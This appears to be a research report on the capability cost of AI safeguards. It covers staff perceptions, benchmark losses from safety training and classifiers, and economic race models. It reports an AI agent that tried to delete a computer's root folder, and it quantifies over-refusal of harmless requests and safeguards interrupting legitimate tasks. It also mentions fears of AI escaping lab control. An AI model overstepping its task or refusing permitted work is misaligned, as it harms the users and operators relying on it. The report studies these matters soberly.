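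Zohar and Luria observed workers' behaviour instead of asking them to rate it themselves, and their results were about as strong as Morrow's. Perceptions of the supervisor and the company, along with the riskiness of the plant, explained about 19% of the differences in observed safety. This makes it less likely that the railway result was just a product of self-reporting. But the studies asked about somewhat different beliefs, and the factories had all volunteered. Observing people after a survey also doesn't show whether their perceptions or their behaviour came first, since a group's habits may be much older than the survey.

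AI labs also have written policies and middle managers who apply them. A safety framework might require "sufficient" safeguards, leaving a team lead to decide whether a borderline test result is good enough a week before launch. If the factory findings carry over, staff will learn more about the lab's priorities from that lead's habits than from the framework. A launch-blocking test, whose failure stops a release, leaves the lead less discretion than a test whose results somebody has to interpret.

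### Executives call safety a cost

For *Safety Should Be a Performance Driver*, Mittal, Piazza and Singh (2024) interviewed 76 executives from about 30 companies in industries such as health care, manufacturing, finance and oil-field services. All 76 described safety as a cost the company pays now to avoid losses later. Although 94% also called safety a core value of their company, only 17% said it was an explicit part of the company's strategy.

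Very few of these executives could have checked whether safety was worth its cost. About a third worked at companies that tracked any safety measure, and 4% at companies that tied such measures to employees' incentives. Although the executives held firm beliefs about safety's effect on the business, none had evidence from their own company linking it to sales, profit margins, customer satisfaction or staff retention.

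More than 70% of them spoke of AI as an investment in growth and of safety as a way to avoid losses. The head of an oil-field services company in Houston wanted to "invest heavily" to get the benefits of AI, but said the company constantly reviewed its spending on safety.

This difference in wording may affect budgets. In an earlier study by one of the three authors, managers gave 60% less to an investment when it was presented as preventing future losses than when it was presented as improving performance. If the investment was the same in both versions, the description alone changed the decision, which is very close to this report's question about AI labs. But the article describes the study in only one sentence and leaves out who the managers were and whether they were spending real money.

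The interviews also call for some caution because the 76 executives came from about 30 companies, so many must have been colleagues, who tend to have similar views. The authors advise organisations on safety and want executives to see it as a source of profit, so they have a reason to stress how few do. Their examples of safety paying for itself vary in quality. One of the better ones is an analysis of 32,061 construction sites in New York City, where mandatory safety training reduced injury rates by 15 to 18% and returned 42% on the money spent. Many of the others are correlations between safety and customer satisfaction, which would appear anyway because well-run companies tend to do well at both.

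Workers notice when a company's strategy doesn't match its stated commitment to safety. Mittal and his co-authors cite a 2022 survey of US workers by AlertMedia, a company that sells emergency communication software, in which 97% considered physical safety at work important but only 54% thought their employer did. Sudden gestures don't seem to help. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP tied all employees' bonuses to safety, but only for one quarter, and most people took it for a publicity stunt. This fits Zohar and Luria's account, in which workers judge priorities from a stable pattern of decisions.

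### Developers of AI agents at IBM

Researchers have mostly interviewed AI developers rather than given them a standard questionnaire on work-safety tension. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents for users. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as databases or other software. The researchers wanted to know which risks the developers noticed, what motivated them to act, and what they were able to do.

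The developers mostly noticed risks that would also make the product worse. Nineteen of the 35 worried about inaccurate models, whose errors can accumulate over a long task, and 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards. Fourteen worried about leaks of confidential or personal data. One developer learned from the company's cybersecurity team that an agent had been trying to find and delete a computer's root folder. The developers paid much less attention to harms less directly tied to the product, such as people losing their jobs to it.

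Safety and performance conflict little for risks of this kind. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is both unsafe and useless, so preventing such mistakes is part of making the product work. The developers also ranked risks largely by their effect on the business, giving higher priority to those that threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), its adoption by users (13), or compliance with regulations (11).

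Twenty-two developers said that safeguards added engineering work, including maintenance after launch. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse or limited its usefulness, ten that safety work competed with other business priorities, and nine that they were short of time. Six mentioned the price of the extra computing. In Leike's terms, many more developers mentioned the development tax than the performance tax. These are counts of who raised each subject in an hour's conversation, so they don't show how serious developers thought each problem was.

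The performance loss developers described arises because safeguards take away some of the independence that makes an agent valuable. Developers required human approval for risky actions, restricted the agent's tools, or replaced its free choice of steps with a fixed sequence. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is.

The developers knew about these drawbacks but had trouble telling how much their safeguards helped. Ten lacked good ways to assess risks. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were unreliable, often because the safeguard was also an AI model. A second model that checks the first one's work can make mistakes too, and one developer called it "another point of failure". It's hard to justify several weeks of engineering to a manager if nobody can show that the agent is safer as a result.

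Developers tended to rank a risk lower when the fix looked easy and higher when nobody fully understood how to fix it. One developer ranked leaks of company data highly for this reason. This suggests that developers don't simply prioritize whatever is easiest, though a highly ranked risk can still go unfixed for months.

Everyone interviewed worked at the same company and had already dealt with risks in their products. Developers who had never tried to add a safeguard might know less about the downsides, or exaggerate them more. The researchers also didn't measure how any safeguard affected a product's performance, so we can't tell from the study whether the 12 developers who described a trade-off were right about its size.

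### Developers who use other companies' models

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software around models that someone else has trained. They interviewed 16 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and compared the answers with 874 reports of real failures from a public database.

The interviewers began by asking developers what they thought about "AI safety". Most took it to mean local engineering faults, such as invented facts, leaked private data, offensive output and unreliable software. One said it meant mainly privacy and factual accuracy. A developer who says in a survey that safety is worth the effort may therefore be thinking of reducing wrong answers rather than preventing a cyberattack.

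The interviewers contributed to this result, though, by steering the conversation back to technical failures when someone brought up indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or superintelligent machines replacing people. At least some of the developers evidently had wider concerns.

In the survey, 64% agreed that the trade-off between performance and preventing failures was a challenge, and 14% disagreed. One interviewee said that more safety usually meant giving up some usefulness or efficiency. But the trade-off had the lowest average score of the 11 challenges, 3.72 out of 5. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest, at 4.26.

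| Obstacle to safety work | IBM developers who raised it (Lee and colleagues) | Downstream developers who agreed (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work or lack of staff | 22 of 35 | 83% |
| Lack of time, or of time and money | 9 of 35 | 74% |
| Worse performance | 12 of 35 | 64% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with a statement is easier than raising the subject unprompted. But in both groups, more people were concerned about the work that safety takes than about a weaker product. Research on the alignment tax mostly measures drops in test scores, which may not be what deters these developers.

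Both studies also found developers who considered safety somebody else's job. Fifteen of the IBM developers described risks that came from another team's component or fell outside their role. Half of the downstream developers relied on their model suppliers to prevent failures, and one said that with a model from Meta, you don't need to think much about the ethical side. If a lab leaves out a safeguard because it expects its customers to add their own, some of those customers will assume the lab has already added it.

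Information about harm also doesn't reliably reach developers. Collecting users' feedback on failures was the least common safety practice in the survey, and about one developer in eight never did it. Developers rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of eight concerns, although it contributed to 31% of the failures in the database.

### Inside the leading labs

IBM's developers and the downstream developers make decisions about products. This report is about decisions at the labs that train the most capable models, and much less is known about what people there believe.

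In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) gave the best-known early account. It described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small company. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained that an unnamed lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it didn't want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another worried that their lab had no adequate way to contain a system that might escape its control.

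This is work-safety tension at the level of a whole company, as seen by an employee. But the report can't show how common the feeling was. Gladstone's chief executive said the project had become a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid a catastrophe, so people with worries were the most likely to come forward. The report doesn't include a count of employees who saw no problem. It is also more than two years old, and both the models and the labs' safety rules have changed a lot since.

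*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)*, a newer set of interviews, gives a friendlier picture. Researchers at leading AI companies and universities discussed the possibility that AI will take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. Everyone from the companies said this was regularly discussed internally, with their employers' encouragement. One was impressed that the leaders raised the concerns themselves. The academics said the subject got little attention where they worked.

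The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A chief executive may talk openly about the dangers of AI and still believe that a particular classifier will drive away customers. The 2026 interviews covered how people see the risk, but a decision to ship a safeguard also depends on how they see the safeguard's drawbacks. Staff may also be careful about what they tell researchers about their own employer. According to Gladstone, many of the people who confided in it feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out publicly.

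Few AI labs have promised to find out what their own staff believe about this conflict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* graded the published safety rules of 12 AI companies. On risk culture, which covers whether a company makes attention to risk part of everyday work, eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. Nvidia got the highest score, 75%, partly for interviewing its engineering teams about early signs of risk. xAI said it might survey employees, but about important future developments in AI rather than whether safety gets in the way of their work. The grades cover only what the companies have written down, so a lab with a poor score may still have a good safety climate.

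Even a good staff survey would cover only part of the problem, because the people who feel a conflict often aren't the ones who approve the release. For example, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o in 2025 although some of its testers had doubts. No published study seems to have measured how large decision-makers believe an alignment tax is, or compared their estimates with the real figure.

In a simple study, a lab could ask the people who approve each release to write down beforehand how they expect a safeguard to affect test scores, cost, launch date and customer complaints, then compare their estimates with what happened. If executives regularly expected a 10% loss and the lab measured 2%, the lab would know it had been turning down safeguards for a bad reason.

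To find out whether beliefs come before behaviour, an AI lab could borrow a design from the chemical industry. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging Process safety climate incident relationships at one year*, matched a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer with each site's safety records from before and after the survey. A lab has too few serious accidents to count, but it could count the tests a team cut short and the safeguards it loosened, and check whether these became more common before or after the team started to see safety as an obstacle.

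## How much capability do AI safeguards cost when someone measures it?

A lab would need measurements to check its executives' estimates of how safeguards affect capability. Researchers measure this by testing the same model with and without a safeguard and comparing the scores. Published results range from a small gain to the loss of two-thirds of a model's test score. Much of this variation comes from researchers' choices of tasks, baseline version of the model, and unit for expressing the difference.

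Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply the usual subtraction of test scores to reasoning, but count any improvement as a tax of zero:

tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks such as maths and coding. A lab that used this formula could never find that safety training had helped. The formula also covers only the tasks that go into J, so a model that starts refusing harmless questions about medicine but still solves equations has a tax of zero.

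### Early measurements on chatbots

In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, the training's effect on performance varied by task. Even after OpenAI partly reversed the losses, the model lagged behind GPT-3 in translation and reading comprehension, but it beat GPT-3 on a test of common-sense sentence completion. People who compared answers directly preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

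*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar losses from Lin and colleagues, who found that training on people's preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best fix they tested was model merging, which combines the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of different versions of a model. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause.

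Results from Anthropic make it hard to defend the claim that safeguards inevitably reduce capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of this loss, known as the safety tax. The 2021 study found that simple measures, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not hurt large models. A year later, Anthropic trained models of several sizes on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The small models got worse on standard tests, but the largest improved when tested without worked examples.

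### Reasoning models lost much more

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on examples of worked reasoning. That training had made the model much better at exams but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

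Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B separately on two data sets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe answers, going through each set five times. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning before the answer. They tested the resulting models on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500), PhD-level science questions (GPQA), and 1,000 new harmful questions.

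| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |

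DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the average exam score. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions.

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning model's score by 31 points, which left it only 8 points below the ordinary model that came before it. The SafeChain version is 16 points above that older model. A lab deciding whether to add the safeguard should compare with the reasoning model, because it would otherwise release that one. A customer upgrading from the older model would notice the difference from the older model instead.

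The average also gives AIME's 30 questions the same weight as MATH500's 500. SafeChain's 10-point loss on AIME amounts to three questions. If every question counts equally, SafeChain's loss shrinks from 7.1 points to 5.2, while DirectRefusal's grows from 30.9 to 36.8.

Two other reasoning models of the same size also did worse on GPQA after safety training. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by 1 point and that of the other, LIMO, by 8. It also didn't make LIMO safer, since the model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

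Training took only 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight high-end chips. In Leike's terms, the development tax was very small and the performance tax very large, the opposite of what most IBM developers complained about.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains a model for reasoning first and safety afterwards. But their procedure is simpler than what labs do. DeepSeek, for example, describes a final stage that trains R1 to be helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. A lab would be unwise to end its best model's training with five rounds of only harmful questions, so these results are better evidence of how large the capability loss can be than of how much labs usually lose.

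### Why learning to refuse can damage reasoning

Training a model on refusals can make it worse at maths, even though the refusals contain no wrong maths, because the model uses the same weights for both. Training changes the weights to make the example answers more likely, and those changes affect everything else the model does. For instance, a model trained on a thousand examples with very short reasoning may start to reason too briefly about equations as well.

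Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training reduces capability because the examples are unfamiliar to the model. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, so the text differs from what the model in training would have written. The more it differs, the more training has to change the weights. Huang and colleagues had already noticed a hint of this when SafeChain's examples, which came from a larger DeepSeek model, did the least damage to the DeepSeek model they tested.

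To test the idea, Xie and colleagues had a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. They used the original text wherever a rewrite was too long or discussed the instructions instead of following them. The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training.

| Safety data | Reasoning score with original text | Reasoning score with rewritten text |
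|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Rewriting hardly affected safety. With DirectRefusal, the model answered 99.5% of harmful requests safely with the original text and 96.3% with the rewritten text, compared with 38.3% before training.

Unfamiliar text therefore probably explains much of the damage from DirectRefusal and R1-ACT. It explains less of the damage from STAR-1, where rewriting recovered only 3 of the 17 lost points. But rewriting a fixed, very short thought may also make it longer and more varied, and either change could account for some of the recovery.

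The researchers also found that ten examples were enough to train the model to refuse effectively. They infer that it had already learned to recognise harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them. If so, labs could train on far fewer refusals and change the weights less.

Sun and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. At each training step there is one direction in which to move the weights to improve safety, g_s, and another to improve reasoning, g_r. For a small step of size η, adding the safety update reduces reasoning performance by about:

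−η × ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. A conflict makes the whole expression positive, so reasoning gets worse. In that case SAVeR² removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning:

corrected g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Suppose a model has only two weights, and reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so a step toward safety would undo some reasoning. The corrected direction is (0, 2), which leaves reasoning unchanged and still moves a long way toward safety. But if the two directions were almost opposite, little of the safety update would remain. To reduce such conflicts, the method picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update.

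The correction is exact only for tiny steps. At the step sizes used in practice, some loss can build up, but Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that shrinks with the square of the step size.

### Methods with a tax near zero

On the usual tests, SAVeR² raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average safety score from 44% to 93%, while its average on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A version with twice as many parameters gained half a point on those five tests.

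However, the smaller model's score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The other four tests in its average stayed level or rose, so most of that drop does not show in the average.

The baseline also favours the method, because SAVeR² trains the model on maths and coding problems alongside safety, and the extra practice could raise its scores. A fairer comparison would be with the same model after the same practice but without the safety examples. Sun and colleagues use that baseline in their derivation, but their main results compare the trained model with the original. The half-point gain is therefore weak evidence for a negative tax.

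A larger loss appeared in tests of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model wrongly refused 4.67% of these before safety training and 47.67% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33% but also lowered the safety score by about 3 points. The tests use only requests that look dangerous, so the refusal rate for ordinary requests would be lower. Still, someone who looked only at the maths scores would conclude that the safeguard barely affected performance.

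A model can also avoid false refusals by being less safe. One trained on SafeChain refused 2% of the harmless requests but gave safe answers to only 59% of the harmful ones.

Alignment pretraining, which adds documents about well-behaved AI before post-training, reduced capability less than refusal training did. Tice and colleagues tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, asking them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. With the documents, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The average score on seven capability tests, taken after post-training, was 49% without the documents, 45% with them added throughout pretraining, and 47% with them added only near the end.

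Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but 4 points out of 49 is 8% of the model's score, and the loss was uneven. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, scores on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while the ability to follow instructions did not change. Adding the documents late preserved most of the science score but lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by 6 points.

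Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers trained each version only once because pretraining is expensive, so they can't say how much scores would vary between identical runs. The baseline may also be unusually strong. The people who built the ordinary pretraining text had tuned it so that models trained on it would do well on several of the same tests, so almost any addition could have lowered the scores a little.

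### Classifiers: computing and false positives

A classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model worse at reasoning. But it needs its own computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares an Anthropic model guarded by classifiers with the same model unguarded, using 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

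A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests. Most of the saving in computing comes from checking conversations in two stages. The first check screens every conversation but takes very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go on to a slower, more accurate classifier. Because the first check doesn't block anything by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

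Suppose a lab spends $1 million a day running its model, which handles 10 million harmless conversations in that time. The older system would add $237,000 to the daily bill and block 38,000 of those conversations, while the newer one would add $10,000 and block 5,000. A manager who relied on the older figures would overestimate the added computing cost more than twentyfold.

The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable. The newer refusal rate comes from a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4. A classifier of a given size also adds a smaller percentage to the compute needed to run a larger model. These classifiers mainly look for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. A classifier for hacking has to handle many more harmless requests, because programmers and security staff routinely ask about similar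 things.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows how much Fable's stricter classifiers and fallbacks reduce its performance. This comparison leaves out any effect of the safety training that both models have had.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard computing tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 5.1 points. The tasks come from fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and mathematical proof. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that hacking isn't one of those fields, so the safeguards were interrupting legitimate work.

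According to a footnote on Anthropic's launch page, which the blog also quotes, the gap comes from tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic therefore seems to have run the test with older classifiers than the ones it shipped, in which case customers may lose less than 5.1 points.

The same gap can look small or large:

- It is about 3 of the 66 tasks.
- It is 8% of Mythos 5.1's score.
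- It is 59% of the model's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Without the stricter safeguards the lead is 8.6 points, and with them it is 3.5.

A customer choosing between Fable and Opus would probably care most about the lead.

The 5.1-point gap is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 10 points. The comparison may be more precise than that because both versions attempted the same tasks, and Anthropic's explanation gives a reason to expect a real gap. The gap was about 3 points for version 5, but the measurements are too uncertain to show whether it has grown.

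The results also depend on how a test scores tasks that a safeguard interrupts. On most of Anthropic's tests, an older Claude model took over and could still earn points. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable got zero for any interrupted task, even if it had been about to finish.

Another test shows that a safeguard's effect can look large or small depending on whether it is counted by run or by turn. When teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuilt computer programs, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. A colleague who wanted to drop the safeguard could accurately quote the first figure to decision-makers, and one who wanted to keep it could just as accurately quote the second.

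These comparisons are still possible with newer models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November releases are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

### A small average can hide a large loss

Outside testers had more trouble with Fable 5, the first public version. They could not access Mythos 5, so they had no unguarded model to compare it with. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

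The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, either letting Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that the classifiers refused or counting those refusals as failures. The two scores on Vals AI's main index were nearly equal, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The classifiers must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, because all the lost points came from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal.

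The 38-point difference shows how much the fallback helps someone whose questions the classifiers block. It doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce Fable's own ability, because neither score comes from a model without safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically, so users there get results closer to the 93% score. Developers who connect their software to the model directly get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on, and those who don't get results closer to the 56% score.

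On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. These rates come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards. Many of the interrupted tasks were scientific, and they may have been harder.

The gap between the index and GPQA Diamond follows from simple arithmetic. If a safeguard diverts a share f of tasks, and the main model would have succeeded on a of them where the fallback succeeds on b, the average loss is:

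f × (a − b)

Suppose the main model completes 60% of tasks, the fallback completes 40%, and the classifier diverts 5% of sessions to the fallback. The average success rate falls by 5% of the 20-point gap, from 60% to 59%. If the diverted sessions are spread evenly over all customers, few people will notice. But if they all belong to the 5% of customers who work in biology, those customers' success rate falls from 60% to 40%, which erases everything they gained by upgrading, while other customers lose nothing. If the system refused those sessions instead of using a fallback, the biologists' success rate would fall to zero and the average would still be 57%.

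Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. But it also routed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biochemist could have used Fable 5 all week and rarely received an answer from it.

The average is the right figure for some decisions, such as how much computing to buy, but it is a poor guide to which customers will leave. A lab could report the loss separately for each profession or subject, as Vals AI did for each test, to find a problem that doesn't show up in the overall score.

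### Can a safeguard make a model better?

Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax is often negative, meaning that safety techniques make models more useful. Their main evidence is the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A raw model that has only learned to predict text may ignore a question or continue it with more questions. Training it on people's preferences makes it answer properly and also makes it less likely to help with a crime. Labs would do much of this training even if they cared only about profit, and they don't need an agreement with rivals to adopt a safety technique that improves their product.

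Critics reply that this training teaches the model both to follow instructions, which makes it more useful, and to refuse some requests, which makes it less useful to some people. The gain can easily outweigh the loss, as it probably did in Anthropic's early experiments, but refusals still make the model less useful than it could be. To measure that loss, a lab would have to compare the finished model with one trained only to be helpful. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, so the company already has what it needs to do this.

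The lab could also have spent the money for a safeguard on improving the model in other ways. Suppose a million dollars of safety training raises a test score by 2 points, and a million dollars of ordinary training would have raised it by 5. The score has gone up, but it is 3 points lower than it could have been. By this standard, a safeguard has a negative tax only if it is the best available way to improve the model.

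The critics are right about refusals, but some other safeguards, such as one that keeps an IBM agent from deleting the wrong folder, also make the product work better. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which measures people mean by "alignment".

Developers also intend some of the capability loss that refusals cause. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, classifiers that blocked requests outright kept Fable 5 from making any progress. This would look like a total loss on a chart of capabilities, but it was the result Anthropic wanted. The unwanted loss falls on people such as security engineers who run the same attacks against their own networks to find vulnerabilities before criminals do.

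## When does it pay a lab to ship a safeguard that costs something?

Besides measuring any drop in test scores, a lab deciding whether to ship a safeguard has to estimate how many sales it will lose, what the work and any delay will cost, and how much harm the safeguard will prevent. Economists have modeled this choice, mostly to find out how rivals affect it. The simplest case to start with is a single lab that cares only about its own money.

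### A rule for a selfish lab

Such a lab should ship a safeguard if:

lost sales + development cost + cost of delay < reduction in the chance of an accident × the accident's cost to the lab

The left side is Leike's three taxes, converted into dollars.

Suppose a lab has sales of $10 billion a year and loses 3% of them for every 1% of performance it gives up. A safeguard costs $50 million to develop and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the lab $20 billion in damages and lost business, so the safeguard is worth 1% of that, or $200 million.

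The safeguard would make the model 0.2% worse, but the executives believe it will make the model 2% worse, which would cost them 6% of sales.

| Case | Lost sales | Development | Delay | Total | Does the lab ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived loss of 2% | $600 million | $50 million | none | $650 million | No |
| True loss of 0.2% | $60 million | $50 million | none | $110 million | Yes |
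| True loss of 0.2%, two weeks late | $60 million | $50 million | $384 million | $494 million | No |

If the launch date is safe, the executives' mistake loses the lab $90 million on average, because the lab gives up a $200 million benefit that would really have cost $110 million. The lab breaks even at a performance loss of 0.5%, so it would need a very precise measurement to decide correctly. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 had a margin of error of several points, which is too wide to distinguish a loss of 0.2% from one of 2%.

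Even a short delay can change the answer, because the $90 million covers only a little over three days of lost sales. But the $384 million loss is calculated as if the lab sold nothing for two weeks and never recovered those sales. A lab usually keeps selling its previous model, so an executive who multiplies revenue by the length of the delay will probably overestimate the loss, unless a rival launches in the meantime.

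The executives can also be wrong about the benefit. If they think the safeguard lowers the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, they value it at $100 million and skip it even when they know its true cost. The benefit may be harder to estimate than the cost, as some of the IBM developers found.

### Harm that the lab doesn't pay for

Suppose the accident would cost society $200 billion, including the lab's $20 billion. Preventing it is then worth $2 billion in expectation, and shipping the safeguard is right in every row of the table. It would still be right if the 2% loss were real and the launch were delayed by two weeks, which together would cost about $1.03 billion.

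Better measurement would therefore correct the lab's decision in the first row but not in the third, where the lab already has accurate information and still makes the wrong choice for everyone else. To change that decision, a court or regulator would have to make the lab pay for about $49 billion of the damage, a quarter of the total.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it a market failure that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

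The law could move some of these costs back to the lab, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing liability rules can do so. Victims may struggle to connect the harm to a particular design choice, partly because labs don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the lab, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user.

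### Racing for a single prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added rivals. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

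A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

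(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% if there are five teams instead, and falls to zero if there are two teams that mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5).

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams know how much safety lowers their score in the race, but their model is easy to extend to teams that overestimate it. If every team believes that safety lowers its score twice as much as it really does, they all act as if µ were half as large. Two bitter rivals then choose s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. No team becomes more likely to win, because they have all cut safety by the same amount.

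More information can also make the race more dangerous. With two very hostile teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When the teams are less hostile, it can be safer for each to know both capabilities than only its own.

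Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

This model describes a single race with one winner. AI labs release several systems a year, and a lab in second place still has customers, so labs have less to gain from a single release than the teams in the model have from winning. The model fits better if labs believe they are close to building an AI that would give its owner a permanent lead.

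### When cheaper safety doesn't make AI safer

When a safeguard reduces performance less, the selfish lab is more likely to ship it. But the lab may then take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it is central to the model behind the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022).

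In the model, companies choose from a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve, so a company could keep the same performance and be safer, or use some of the improvement to build a more powerful and riskier system. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains that competition can push companies to use the whole improvement for performance. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

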